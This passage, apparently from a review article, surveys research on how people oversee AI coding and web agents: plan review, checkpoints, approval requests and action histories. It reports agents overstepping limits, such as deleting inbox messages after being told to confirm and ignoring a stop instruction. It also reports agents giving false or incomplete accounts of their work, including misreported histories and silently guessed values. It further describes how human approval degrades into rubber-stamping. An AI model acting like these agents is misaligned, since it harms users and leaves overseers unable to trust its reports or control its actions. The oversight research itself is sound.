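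Five of the ten practitioners had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often for a reason such as being able to undo the change or intending to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the resulting code line by line, which seems sensible. But another said that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour when the team deployed the software.

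Reading the plans more closely would not have solved every problem. One agent proposed connecting two systems, which was impossible because of a network restriction mentioned only deep in another team's internal wiki. Another interviewee worked with constraints that existed only "in someone's head". A reader can't tell from an ordinary plan whether the agent looked for such constraints, and a polished plan can make it seem that it did.

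Even people who found a problem could struggle to get it fixed. They usually had to describe the relevant passage in a chat message. One plan had several numbered lists that each started again at 1, so a number alone didn't identify an item. One practitioner had started writing comments directly in the plan and telling the agent to "check my comments".

### What Waypoint adds to a plan

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for a popular code editor, to deal with these problems. It gives existing coding agents instructions for writing a plan in a particular format. The plan is stored with the code as a file, so it remains available after the session ends.

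It opens with the expected result and a list of what the work will not include. A section called the context boundary then records which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected and which it could not reach. For the network restriction, this section might have shown that the agent had never seen the other team's wiki. A reader who knew the wiki mattered could then have pointed out the gap.

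The plan then lists the agent's assumptions and labels each with the evidence for it. For example, one task in the experiment was to plan a trash folder for a bookmark manager, and the agent might assume that the search function ignores deleted bookmarks. If the agent has seen this in the code, the plan names the file and the relevant part of it. The evidence might instead be a named outside source or a test that the agent will run later. If there is no evidence, the plan has to state what would happen if the assumption were false. In this example, deleted bookmarks would still appear in search results.

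Important decisions appear separately, with the reason for each choice and the alternatives the agent rejected. The agent can flag a decision that departs from the request or affects security. Readers can compare options to some extent, as the military operators did when they saw two plans side by side, but here the agent has already chosen one option and argued against the others.

Each phase of the plan ends with acceptance criteria, which are pass-or-fail conditions for the finished work. One criterion might be that a search for a deleted bookmark returns nothing, listed with the command that tests this and the expected result. Some criteria need human judgment, such as whether a page looks right, and the agent is not allowed to mark those as complete. Detailed instructions for the agent are in collapsed sections that the reader can open.

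A reviewer can comment on any passage, edit it, reject an assumption or decision, or add a criterion. Waypoint treats anything the reviewer does not reject as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this because a confirmation button beside every assumption would probably have led to more reflexive clicking. But an assumption nobody read looks the same in the record as one somebody checked.

The agent also writes the labels. After drafting the plan, it rereads the text for unstated assumptions, but it may miss some. A reader can open the file cited as evidence to check whether it supports the claim, but will find it much harder to notice a missing assumption.

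### Sixteen developers and thirty-two plans

Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the built-in plan modes of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for the bookmark manager, using Waypoint for one and a built-in mode for the other. The features were the trash folder and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand within a list. None of the developers had worked with the code before, and each decided when a plan was ready for the agent to carry out.

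Once they had a first plan, participants took an average of 18.0 minutes to review and revise it with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the built-in modes, including time spent waiting for the agent to revise the plan. There were 21 rounds of revision with each, but participants' messages and comments contained 83 separate points with Waypoint and 54 with the built-in modes.

| What the point concerned | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
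|---|---|---|
| Tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification or more detail | 25 | 14 |
| How the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Directing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

The mix of comments improved with Waypoint, as well as the number. Participants raised 35 points about tests or the software's behaviour, compared with 13 when they used the built-in modes. With those modes, they spent more of their effort getting the plan into a readable form and telling the agent how to proceed.

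Much of that gain may reflect the extra time. Across 16 sessions with Waypoint, participants raised 35 points in 288 minutes, or about one every eight minutes. Across 16 with an ordinary plan, they raised 13 points in 131 minutes, or about one every ten. Waypoint apparently kept people reviewing for longer without making each minute much more productive. That is still useful, because participants could have spent 18 minutes on an ordinary plan and most did not. In seven of the 32 sessions, however, the participant raised no points.

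Participants rated their sense of control at 4.13 out of 5 on average with Waypoint, compared with 3.25 with the built-in modes. With Waypoint, they also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions, trusted the tool more, and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan. Their reported workload did not differ significantly. When asked to choose, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

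A short quiz did not confirm this. Participants answered three questions from memory after each task, and their scores did not differ significantly between the two ways of working. The quiz was a weak test because two questions were about the bookmark manager's existing code and only one was about the participant's own plan. With 16 people, it could also easily have missed a real improvement. But the evidence that Waypoint improved understanding consists of what participants said when comparing the two tools, and they had watched a tutorial on one of them.

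So trust rose without a measured rise in understanding. This could be a warning sign, but it doesn't show that participants were falsely reassured, because the extra trust may have been deserved. The researchers did not plant flaws in the plans, so nobody knows whether participants would have trusted a bad Waypoint plan more than a bad ordinary one.

The researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. Every implementation passed every test of the required features, as did 16 further runs in which the agent received the task without a plan. For these two tasks, current agents apparently didn't need a reviewed plan to build the features the tests covered.

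However, the tests checked the database and server but not the pages that users see. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed even though it stopped after the server part and left out the planned web and mobile features.

Felder and colleagues therefore also tracked the participants' own requests. They found 51 "commitments", which were requests that had entered an accepted plan and that they could check against the finished work. One participant, for example, wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a count of the days remaining. Agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 commitments in Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in ordinary plans.

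Six of the seven failures with ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. One participant had the full task description copied into the plan so that the agent could compare the finished work with each requirement, but the agent never did. These omissions are easy to miss because the software may work without the requested check.

The difference can't be credited entirely to better review, because Waypoint also instructs the agent, after approval, to work through the acceptance criteria and attach evidence to each one it can test. Those instructions make the agent less likely to forget a test, regardless of how carefully anyone read the plan. The two sets of commitments also differed in size and content. The extra checking added time and expense, with the average Waypoint implementation taking 21.7 minutes and costing $4.15, compared with 15.0 minutes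 and $3.29.

The experiment shows that the finished software usually reflected participants' requests. Because participants never saw the code or the attached evidence, it does not show whether a record of criteria and evidence would have helped them judge the result.

### Replanning after seeing results

With Waypoint, the developer settles the plan before the agent starts. This works best when people know what they want, but they often find that out only after seeing something they don't want. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets users keep changing the plan as the work goes on.

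Cocoa is a document editor for researchers. A user highlights a question, the agent proposes several plans, and the one the user chooses becomes an editable list of steps in the document. Each step is assigned to either the agent or the user. For example, the agent might search for papers, wait for the user to pick the best ones, and use those in the next step. The user can correct the results of a step, rewrite later steps and run them again.

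Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers use Cocoa for one question from their own work and an ordinary chat window for another, with the same agent behind both. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. They did not find it significantly harder to use or more useful. The chat window had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing the plan from the benefit of correcting results along the way.

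Participants accepted most steps as the agent had proposed them. Of 86 completed steps, they edited 28 and reassigned 15. They were more selective about what the agent found, deleting about one in six of the papers, topics and other items it returned. The study did not check whether these deletions were right, but a list of papers gives an expert something specific to judge, while a step such as "Search for relevant papers" is hard to object to before seeing the results.

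Most participants in the lab study gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and did more of the work themselves, including close reading and decisions about the direction of the research. One often did the last step of a plan without the agent because it concerned the project's main new idea and nobody had done it before, "so I don't trust the agent". This is a sensible way to divide the work, and people needed some practice to arrive at it.

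### What an approval rate shows

The share of plans that users approve is a simpler statistic than any from these experiments, and it comes from products in use. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports this share for HULA, an agent that engineers at the software company Atlassian used for two months in 2024. HULA identified the files a task would affect and described the change to each. Engineers could edit this plan before telling the agent to write the code.

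HULA produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 (82%) of them. The agent then produced code for 376 tasks. Engineers submitted code from 95 tasks for review by colleagues, and 56 of those changes entered the company's software. Only 13% of the approved plans led to code that the company adopted through this route.

The drop after approval could have happened even if most of the plans were good. The agent, which ran on GPT-4, could have written poor code from a good plan, and engineers could also copy the code elsewhere and finish it themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a plan as approved when the engineer went on to the coding stage, so the 82% could include poor plans, or plans that engineers hadn't understood, if they just wanted to see what the agent would produce. The rest could include plans that engineers left because they got distracted, as well as plans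 they rejected.

Going ahead with a doubtful plan can also be reasonable, because the agent does the work, the engineer can throw the code away, and seeing the code may be the quickest way to judge the plan. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA as far as the coding stage, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. The 41% is a share of engineers and the approval rate is a share of tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Still, it seems unlikely that engineers approved 82% of the plans because they had read them and found them accurate.

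Approving a plan in order to see the resulting code is safe only if someone then looks at that code. In interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*), cited by Felder and colleagues, some developers treated the plan as a substitute for the agent's actual work.

Users may even approve a plan by accident. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but pressing it while the approval prompt is open approves the plan. A company could test whether users understand what they approve by asking them a few questions about the plan afterwards, or by inserting a known flaw into some plans and counting how many people still approve them.

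## Checkpoints and approval requests during the run

A plan can't show mistakes the agent hasn't made yet, and the final report may come too late to prevent them. Many products therefore involve the user again during the run by requesting approval for an action, pausing after a group of steps, or showing the agent's screen live.

### What the user sees and can still change

An approval request holds up one action until the user answers. In Osaurus, whose agents can operate other applications, the request appears as a confirmation card in the chat window. According to Osaurus' *Computer Use*, the card shows the app, the action, what the agent will click and any text it will type, and the user can allow or deny the action. The great advantage of this display is that the user sees it before the action happens. But the card covers only that action, and one that shows a click on "Continue" may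 reveal little about what comes next.

Pausing after a group of steps lets the user review more of the work at once. The user might see a full shopping cart and a list of the actions that filled it, point out a wrong item, and have the agent redo the steps from there. But the user can't take back an email the agent sent along the way, so pausing this way is safe only when the user can undo everything the agent does between pauses.

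A live view of the browser or desktop usually lets the user take over at any time, but the agent doesn't wait for the user, and most people can't react quickly enough to stop a wrong click. Developers do supervise agents this way, and the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* identified real-time monitoring as one of four forms of oversight, along with setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the work afterwards.

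The damage a mistake does depends more on the action than on the display. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that even a simple click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. They also warn that the screen can change between when an agent looks at it and when it acts. Waiting for a user's approval lengthens that gap.

In coding, obviously irreversible actions seem to be rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, searched the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions for commands such as recursive deletions and forced overwriting of a project's history. Of 355,942 actions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched. Asking for approval of only those actions would have interrupted developers about once every five sessions. But the search would have missed other irreversible actions, and agents that shop or send messages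 presumably take more of them.

A checkpoint also can't rely on an instruction alone, because the agent may ignore it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. If the surrounding software blocks each action until the user answers, the checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

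### Choosing when to pause

Frequent checks take time, but errors spread when users check too rarely. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem, in which the best checkpoints minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly.

In an initial observational study, eight people supervised commercial and open-source agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task, then checked only at the end of later ones. Seven of the eight disliked this. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take over the agent's screen. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one travel booking, the activity list recorded a click on July 4, but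 the screenshot showed July 9 selected.

Participants usually compared the final screen with what they expected and, if it looked wrong, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from that point. Zhou and colleagues call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

Participants did not always find the mistake. In two of the 40 trials, the agent chose a more expensive hotel with better transport links, and they couldn't say whether that was wrong. In three others, they saw that the game had gone badly but did not identify where the problem began, because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

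The model needs five inputs for each step: the chance that the agent gets it right, and the time it takes to confirm it, inspect it during diagnosis, correct it and redo it. It assumes that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong until someone fixes it. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish from there is:

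expected time = time to confirm step *j* + (chance that all steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right × best expected time from *j*) + the sum, over every step *m* that could be the first wrong one, of [chance that *m* is the first wrong step × (time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct *m* + time to redo *m* to *j* + best expected time from *m* − 1)]

The software calculates the expected time for every possible next checkpoint and picks the one with the lowest. It starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards, because each calculation uses the lowest expected times for later steps. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the software calculates a new schedule.

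Zhou and colleagues' simulated image-editing task has 16 steps, and the agent gets each one right 91% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds. The figures below come from applying the formula to this example with evenly spaced checks. They leave out the time spent explaining corrections, since the user has to explain every error under any schedule.

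| When the user checks | Scheduled checks | Chance that the first check finds an error | Expected time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 16 | 9% | 196 seconds |
| Every two steps | 8 | 17% | 126 seconds |
| Every four steps | 4 | 31% | 106 seconds |
| Every eight steps | 2 | 53% | 124 seconds |
| Only at the end | 1 | 78% | 187 seconds |

A user who checks every step spends at least 160 seconds confirming steps and usually finds nothing wrong. A user who checks only at the end will probably find an error, search a long history for it, and then wait for the agent to redo much of the task. Checking every four steps avoids most of the time spent confirming and most of the time spent searching and waiting.

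The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In their model of this task, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent with 70% accuracy per step needs a check after nearly every step, while one with 99% accuracy needs only the final check. When they made a few steps more error-prone than the rest, the checkpoints clustered at those steps.

In a test of the approach, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and Overcooked tasks. The agent's scripted mistakes were based on real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Each participant tried both the model's intermediate checkpoints and a single check at the end. With intermediate checkpoints, tasks took 13.54% less time on average, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. These checkpoints saved the most time when the agent made its mistake early.

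Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as shopping, although agents often failed at them. Checks scheduled according to real error rates can therefore feel intrusive on tasks where people need them.

The model also depends on the user always recognising a wrong state, which makes silent defects a serious problem. If a user confirms a total that contains a guessed youth price, the software marks all the steps so far as correct. When something else goes wrong later, the user searches only the steps after that checkpoint, so a careless confirmation can hide the earlier error more thoroughly than no confirmation would.

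Another simplification is that the model weights a second of the agent's time the same as a second of the user's. People who can do something else while the agent redoes its work may prefer fewer interruptions than would be optimal under the model. The model also leaves out financial and other harm, so Zhou and colleagues recommend compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

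### Watching for trouble

Some websites make supervision harder through dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a fee that appears late. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation. Even when their written reasoning mentioned it, they tended to prioritise finishing the task.

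In one case, a GPT-4o agent subscribing to a content creator ticked a box consenting to personalised advertising. It assumed that subscribing required this and did not ask the user. Any system in which the agent decides when to ask for approval has this weakness, because an agent that mistakes a trap for a routine step has no reason to ask.

In the second part of the study, people supervised the best-performing agent in a watch mode, where they could override it and then let it resume. Together they avoided more of the dark patterns, but still fell for some. Supervision also increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. Someone following an agent's clicks may look mainly where it is acting and miss the ticked box elsewhere on the page. People who used the sites without an agent had weaknesses of their own, such as clicking out of habit,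 which supervisors presumably share.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the user and agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action was visible.

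When a company reports that a display made its agent safer, the display may have reduced the agent's problematic actions without making users any better at recognising them. Those users would still be poorly prepared for the ones that remain. He and colleagues found no overall benefit from plan editing, but they counted correct results rather than problematic actions, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

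Even when participants had the controls, whether they intervened also depended on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgment. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that involving people as much as possible does not by itself make oversight effective. A live view may show the ticked box for several seconds, but it looks to the user like any other box on the form.

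### Approving requests one at a time

With an approval request, users at least know that they have a decision to make. Yan tested how well 113 people with no professional software background made such decisions. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another left the decisions to a model. A third group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

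The group with standing rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved each action, even though people set such rules calmly and in advance. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group with rules also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the model did (3.2 to 25.8).

This is because most participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions triggered approval requests. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

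These counts also allow a rough estimate of the other group's performance. At four rules each, 140 rules means 35 people, who faced 245 excessive actions in total and blocked about 40% of them. The people asked to approve every action blocked 20 percentage points more, or about 60%, so they let through roughly two in five despite seeing a request for each one.

Tiredness doesn't fully explain this. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, yet people with fewer requests approved more of the excessive ones. Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since users can welcome an action they hadn't thought to ask for. The study was also a simulation, so participants weren't risking their own money or messages.

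In a larger test, professional testers did much worse. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on data that Anthropic released in August, describes how researchers secretly replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests.

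Repetition evidently made testers more likely to approve the dangerous command, but about five in six approved it even near the start. They worked in isolated test environments, where the command could do little harm, and might have been more careful on their own computers. Yan's participants had an easier job in one respect, because the requests they saw described everyday consequences rather than terminal commands.

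In the same test, the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has an interest in a product that interrupts people less, but it has also published less flattering results. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of these misses, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but most of the testers' approvals were not careful.

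### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that the figure was 97% for individual requests by August 2026. Attentive users with a good agent could also accept this many requests, so these rates don't prove that users approve requests without reading them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. One user refuses all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones. Another approves all 10 dangerous requests and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both users approve 97% of requests, even though only the first caught any dangerous actions. Researchers need to know which requests deserved refusal to distinguish these users, so Anthropic's planted command is more informative than its approval rate.

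An approval rate shows how often requests change what the agent does. At 97%, users answer about 33 requests for each one they refuse. Answering that many may be worthwhile before bank transfers but is hard to justify before every file edit. A rising rate is hard to interpret, because users may be getting tired while the agent is also getting better.

Low approval rates call for the same caution, because a user might reject a plan just to ask for a small change. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which the commentary takes as a sign that people are good at judging plans, but the figure doesn't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones.

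Approval rates also leave out everyone who has stopped receiving requests. By June 2026, according to the same commentary, 43% of active users had set rules that amounted to almost unconditional approval, such as allowing any Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users who find the requests least useful are probably the most likely to switch them off, so those who still receive them may not be typical.

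People switch off approval requests more often as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions. The study itself, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), notes that part of the increase may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences, because Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time.

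The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, but the increase may also partly reflect a change in how users stop the agent. Someone who approves each action can refuse a request, while someone who has switched off requests has to interrupt.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions about whether to approve an agent's action depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. For example, a developer might approve a deletion in a disposable test folder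 but refuse the same command on a live system.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. This is a problem for any product that offers to stop asking after a series of approvals. They also recommend that requests make clear whether the user can reverse the action, and that users be able to refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach. Someone who refuses a deletion may want the agent to archive the files instead, or to leave the folder alone, and a plain "deny" button doesn't let them specify which.

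## Action histories: step lists, summaries and checklists

Unlike an approval request, which concerns a single action, an action history covers the whole run, and users often open it only after the work is done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues have looked most closely at how well people check an agent's work this way, in three studies with twelve participants each. They tested Magentic-UI's ordinary history first, then three kinds of summary, and finally a checklist linked to the full history. Each new design was meant to fix problems with the previous one.

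### The ordinary list of steps

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so that they had to leave the agent alone and come back to it. Besides the aquarium question, they asked it to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart and to save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website to a file.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
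| Tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended in a wrong result, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices, such as the non-resident price, unless the participant had asked for something else. These are joint failures of agent and user, because participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The counts don't show how many participants believed the wrong results. Noticing a problem didn't guarantee success, since the three people who spotted the estimated youth price still didn't get the right answer.

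In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll down through the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. A history of such a run can accurately list the steps the agent took, such as opening the site, reading the page and saving the recipes it saw, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to scroll.

The wrong pizza order was different because the history itself was false. It listed three items in the cart when there were two. *ReUseIt* (2025), which also tested web agents with users, suggests that the software compare the agent's summary with the actual page and flag any mismatch. That would probably have caught the missing item. It would have helped less with the recipes, because everything the agent reported was on the page.

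Participants checked the results in very different ways. Some looked mainly at the final answer, and others investigated only if something in it seemed unlikely. One said they started with the summary and opened the details after seeing "signs of inaccuracy". Waiting for such signs is sensible when time is limited, but it misses silent defects, which give the user no reason to open the steps.

### Too much detail or too little

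Nine of the twelve participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, too repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. One said that after missing the moment something happened, "it's hard for me to go back".

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how much of a typical history a reader needs. Two researchers went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps needed to check the answer, such as applying a filter or reading a price. The runs averaged 12.26 steps, of which only 3.09 (about 25%) were necessary. In the other steps, the agent loaded home pages, scrolled, retried things that had failed or followed searches it later abandoned. The marking took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes a run, which is far longer than most people would spend on an everyday question.

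To show only the useful quarter, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that picks out the relevant pages and reopens them for the user. It missed 14% of the pages the researchers had marked. A deeper difficulty is that which steps are useful depends on what went wrong. The researchers' rules excluded failed attempts, which are clutter in most runs. In the aquarium task, however, a reviewer most needs to know about the agent's failed search for the youth price, because it explains where the estimate came from.

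Magentic-UI's collapsed summaries can hide the guessed price too. Errors in carrying out a step are visible only in the details, but an action history that includes every detail is too long to read, and shortening it may remove the one that reveals the error.

Participants wanted a short overview from which they could open the details. That avoids the dilemma only if they can also tell from the overview which details to open.

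### Three shorter histories

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of overview by hand. Participants imagined that they had assigned a task and come back to find it finished. They then judged whether the answer was right, with the full Magentic-UI history available beside the overview.

The flowchart had a box for each main action and arrows showing their order. Clicking a box opened the matching screenshots, with the relevant part highlighted. The cited narrative was a short text that gave the answer, justified it and briefly described how the agent had reached it. Underlined phrases opened the screenshots.

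The last design was a list of requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, and one can usually write it down before the run. For example, if the user wants the price of a Friday train ticket, the agent must have searched for Friday trains. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests. Waypoint's plans contain similar lists, but those describe work the agent has not done yet.

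| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited narrative | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The requirements list did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six verdicts. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the results mix the effect of the design with the difficulty of the tasks. One of the wrong answers shown with the flowchart was a link to files of the dog genome, which most people would struggle to judge with any display. One shown with the requirements list named five gyms near a museum in West Virginia, of which only two were right. A reader could check each gym against the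 stated distance.

The scoring also favoured the cited narrative, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for both of its wrong answers but for only one of the two wrong answers in each of the other designs.

The requirements list may have succeeded partly because participants checked the full history more often when using it. They did so eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the narrative. One participant complained that the list's "context is very torn apart". A confusing display could help by prompting people to check the evidence, but designers would presumably prefer to encourage checking without causing confusion.

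With all three designs, reviewing the agent's work took about as long as participants thought they would need to do the task themselves. Their average estimates, made before each review, were between 7 and 8 minutes. The comparison is rough, because participants were thinking aloud as they reviewed and the highest estimate they could choose was "10+" minutes. But it suggests that careful review can use up most of the time that delegating the task was supposed to save.

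In participants' overall preference rankings, the requirements list came first and the full Magentic-UI history came last. Eight of them also ranked the designs by how well they would support checking, and the full history came first. People seem to believe that the details help with checking, but they would prefer not to read them.

### When the process looks reasonable

In this study, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the twelve participants gave such a reason. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct. Another thought the process resembled what they would have done.

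Users can spot a missing step by comparing the agent's process with their own. In one task, the agent had to find Yellowstone hikes that several people with children had recommended. A participant caught the error because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. The comparison works poorly when the agent includes the right step but does it badly, because a box marked "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found every price or guessed one.

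A reasonable process is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but often very little. Suppose that the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and in 85% of runs with wrong ones. These figures are invented. A user who starts out thinking that the answer is as likely to be right as wrong should then update as follows:

chance that the answer is right = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

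After following a sensible flowchart from start to finish, the user has learned almost nothing but may feel much surer than they should.

Some participants accepted wrong answers just because the display included evidence. One noted approvingly that it had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Several didn't open all the screenshots when a point had more than one, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

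An experiment with more people, but no agents, found a similar tendency. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers and earned a small bonus per correct verdict. The groups differed in what they saw besides the answer.

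| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures are slightly more favorable to reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by seven points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a four-point difference is about four verdicts, and even the seven-point improvement could be due to chance.

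The stronger evidence about plausibility is that participants accepted more answers when they found the reasoning helpful, but judged those answers less accurately. When they said the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and only 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their verdicts were correct.

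These participants couldn't check the answers against any other source, but people reading an agent's history often can. This makes it more important for the history to point them to something they can check.

### A checklist linked to the evidence

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept Magentic-UI's full history and added a list of requirements and assumptions, a short cited summary, highlights in the text and screenshots, and links to the websites. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting a requirement scrolled the history to the relevant text and screenshot.

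Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary history and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers rotated the sets so that each task appeared with both displays. Participants could use the browser freely.

| Measure | Ordinary history | Linked checklist | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
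| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The researchers don't report the error detection rate separately, but it can be calculated from the average confidence ratings. There were 48 verdicts with each display, 24 of them on wrong answers. Participants rated their confidence in whole numbers, so each average is a whole-number total divided by the number of verdicts behind it. With the ordinary history, 3.54 is 46 ÷ 13 and 3.64 is 40 ÷ 11. With the checklist, 4.23 is 55 ÷ 13 and 4.82 is 53 ÷ 11. These counts also fit the overall accuracy.

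By this calculation, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary history and none with the checklist, which accounts for the whole difference between 73% and 77%.

There is no sign that the checklist helped people catch errors, but 24 verdicts per display are too few to rule out a real effect. Even assuming the verdicts are independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference in detection runs from 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better.

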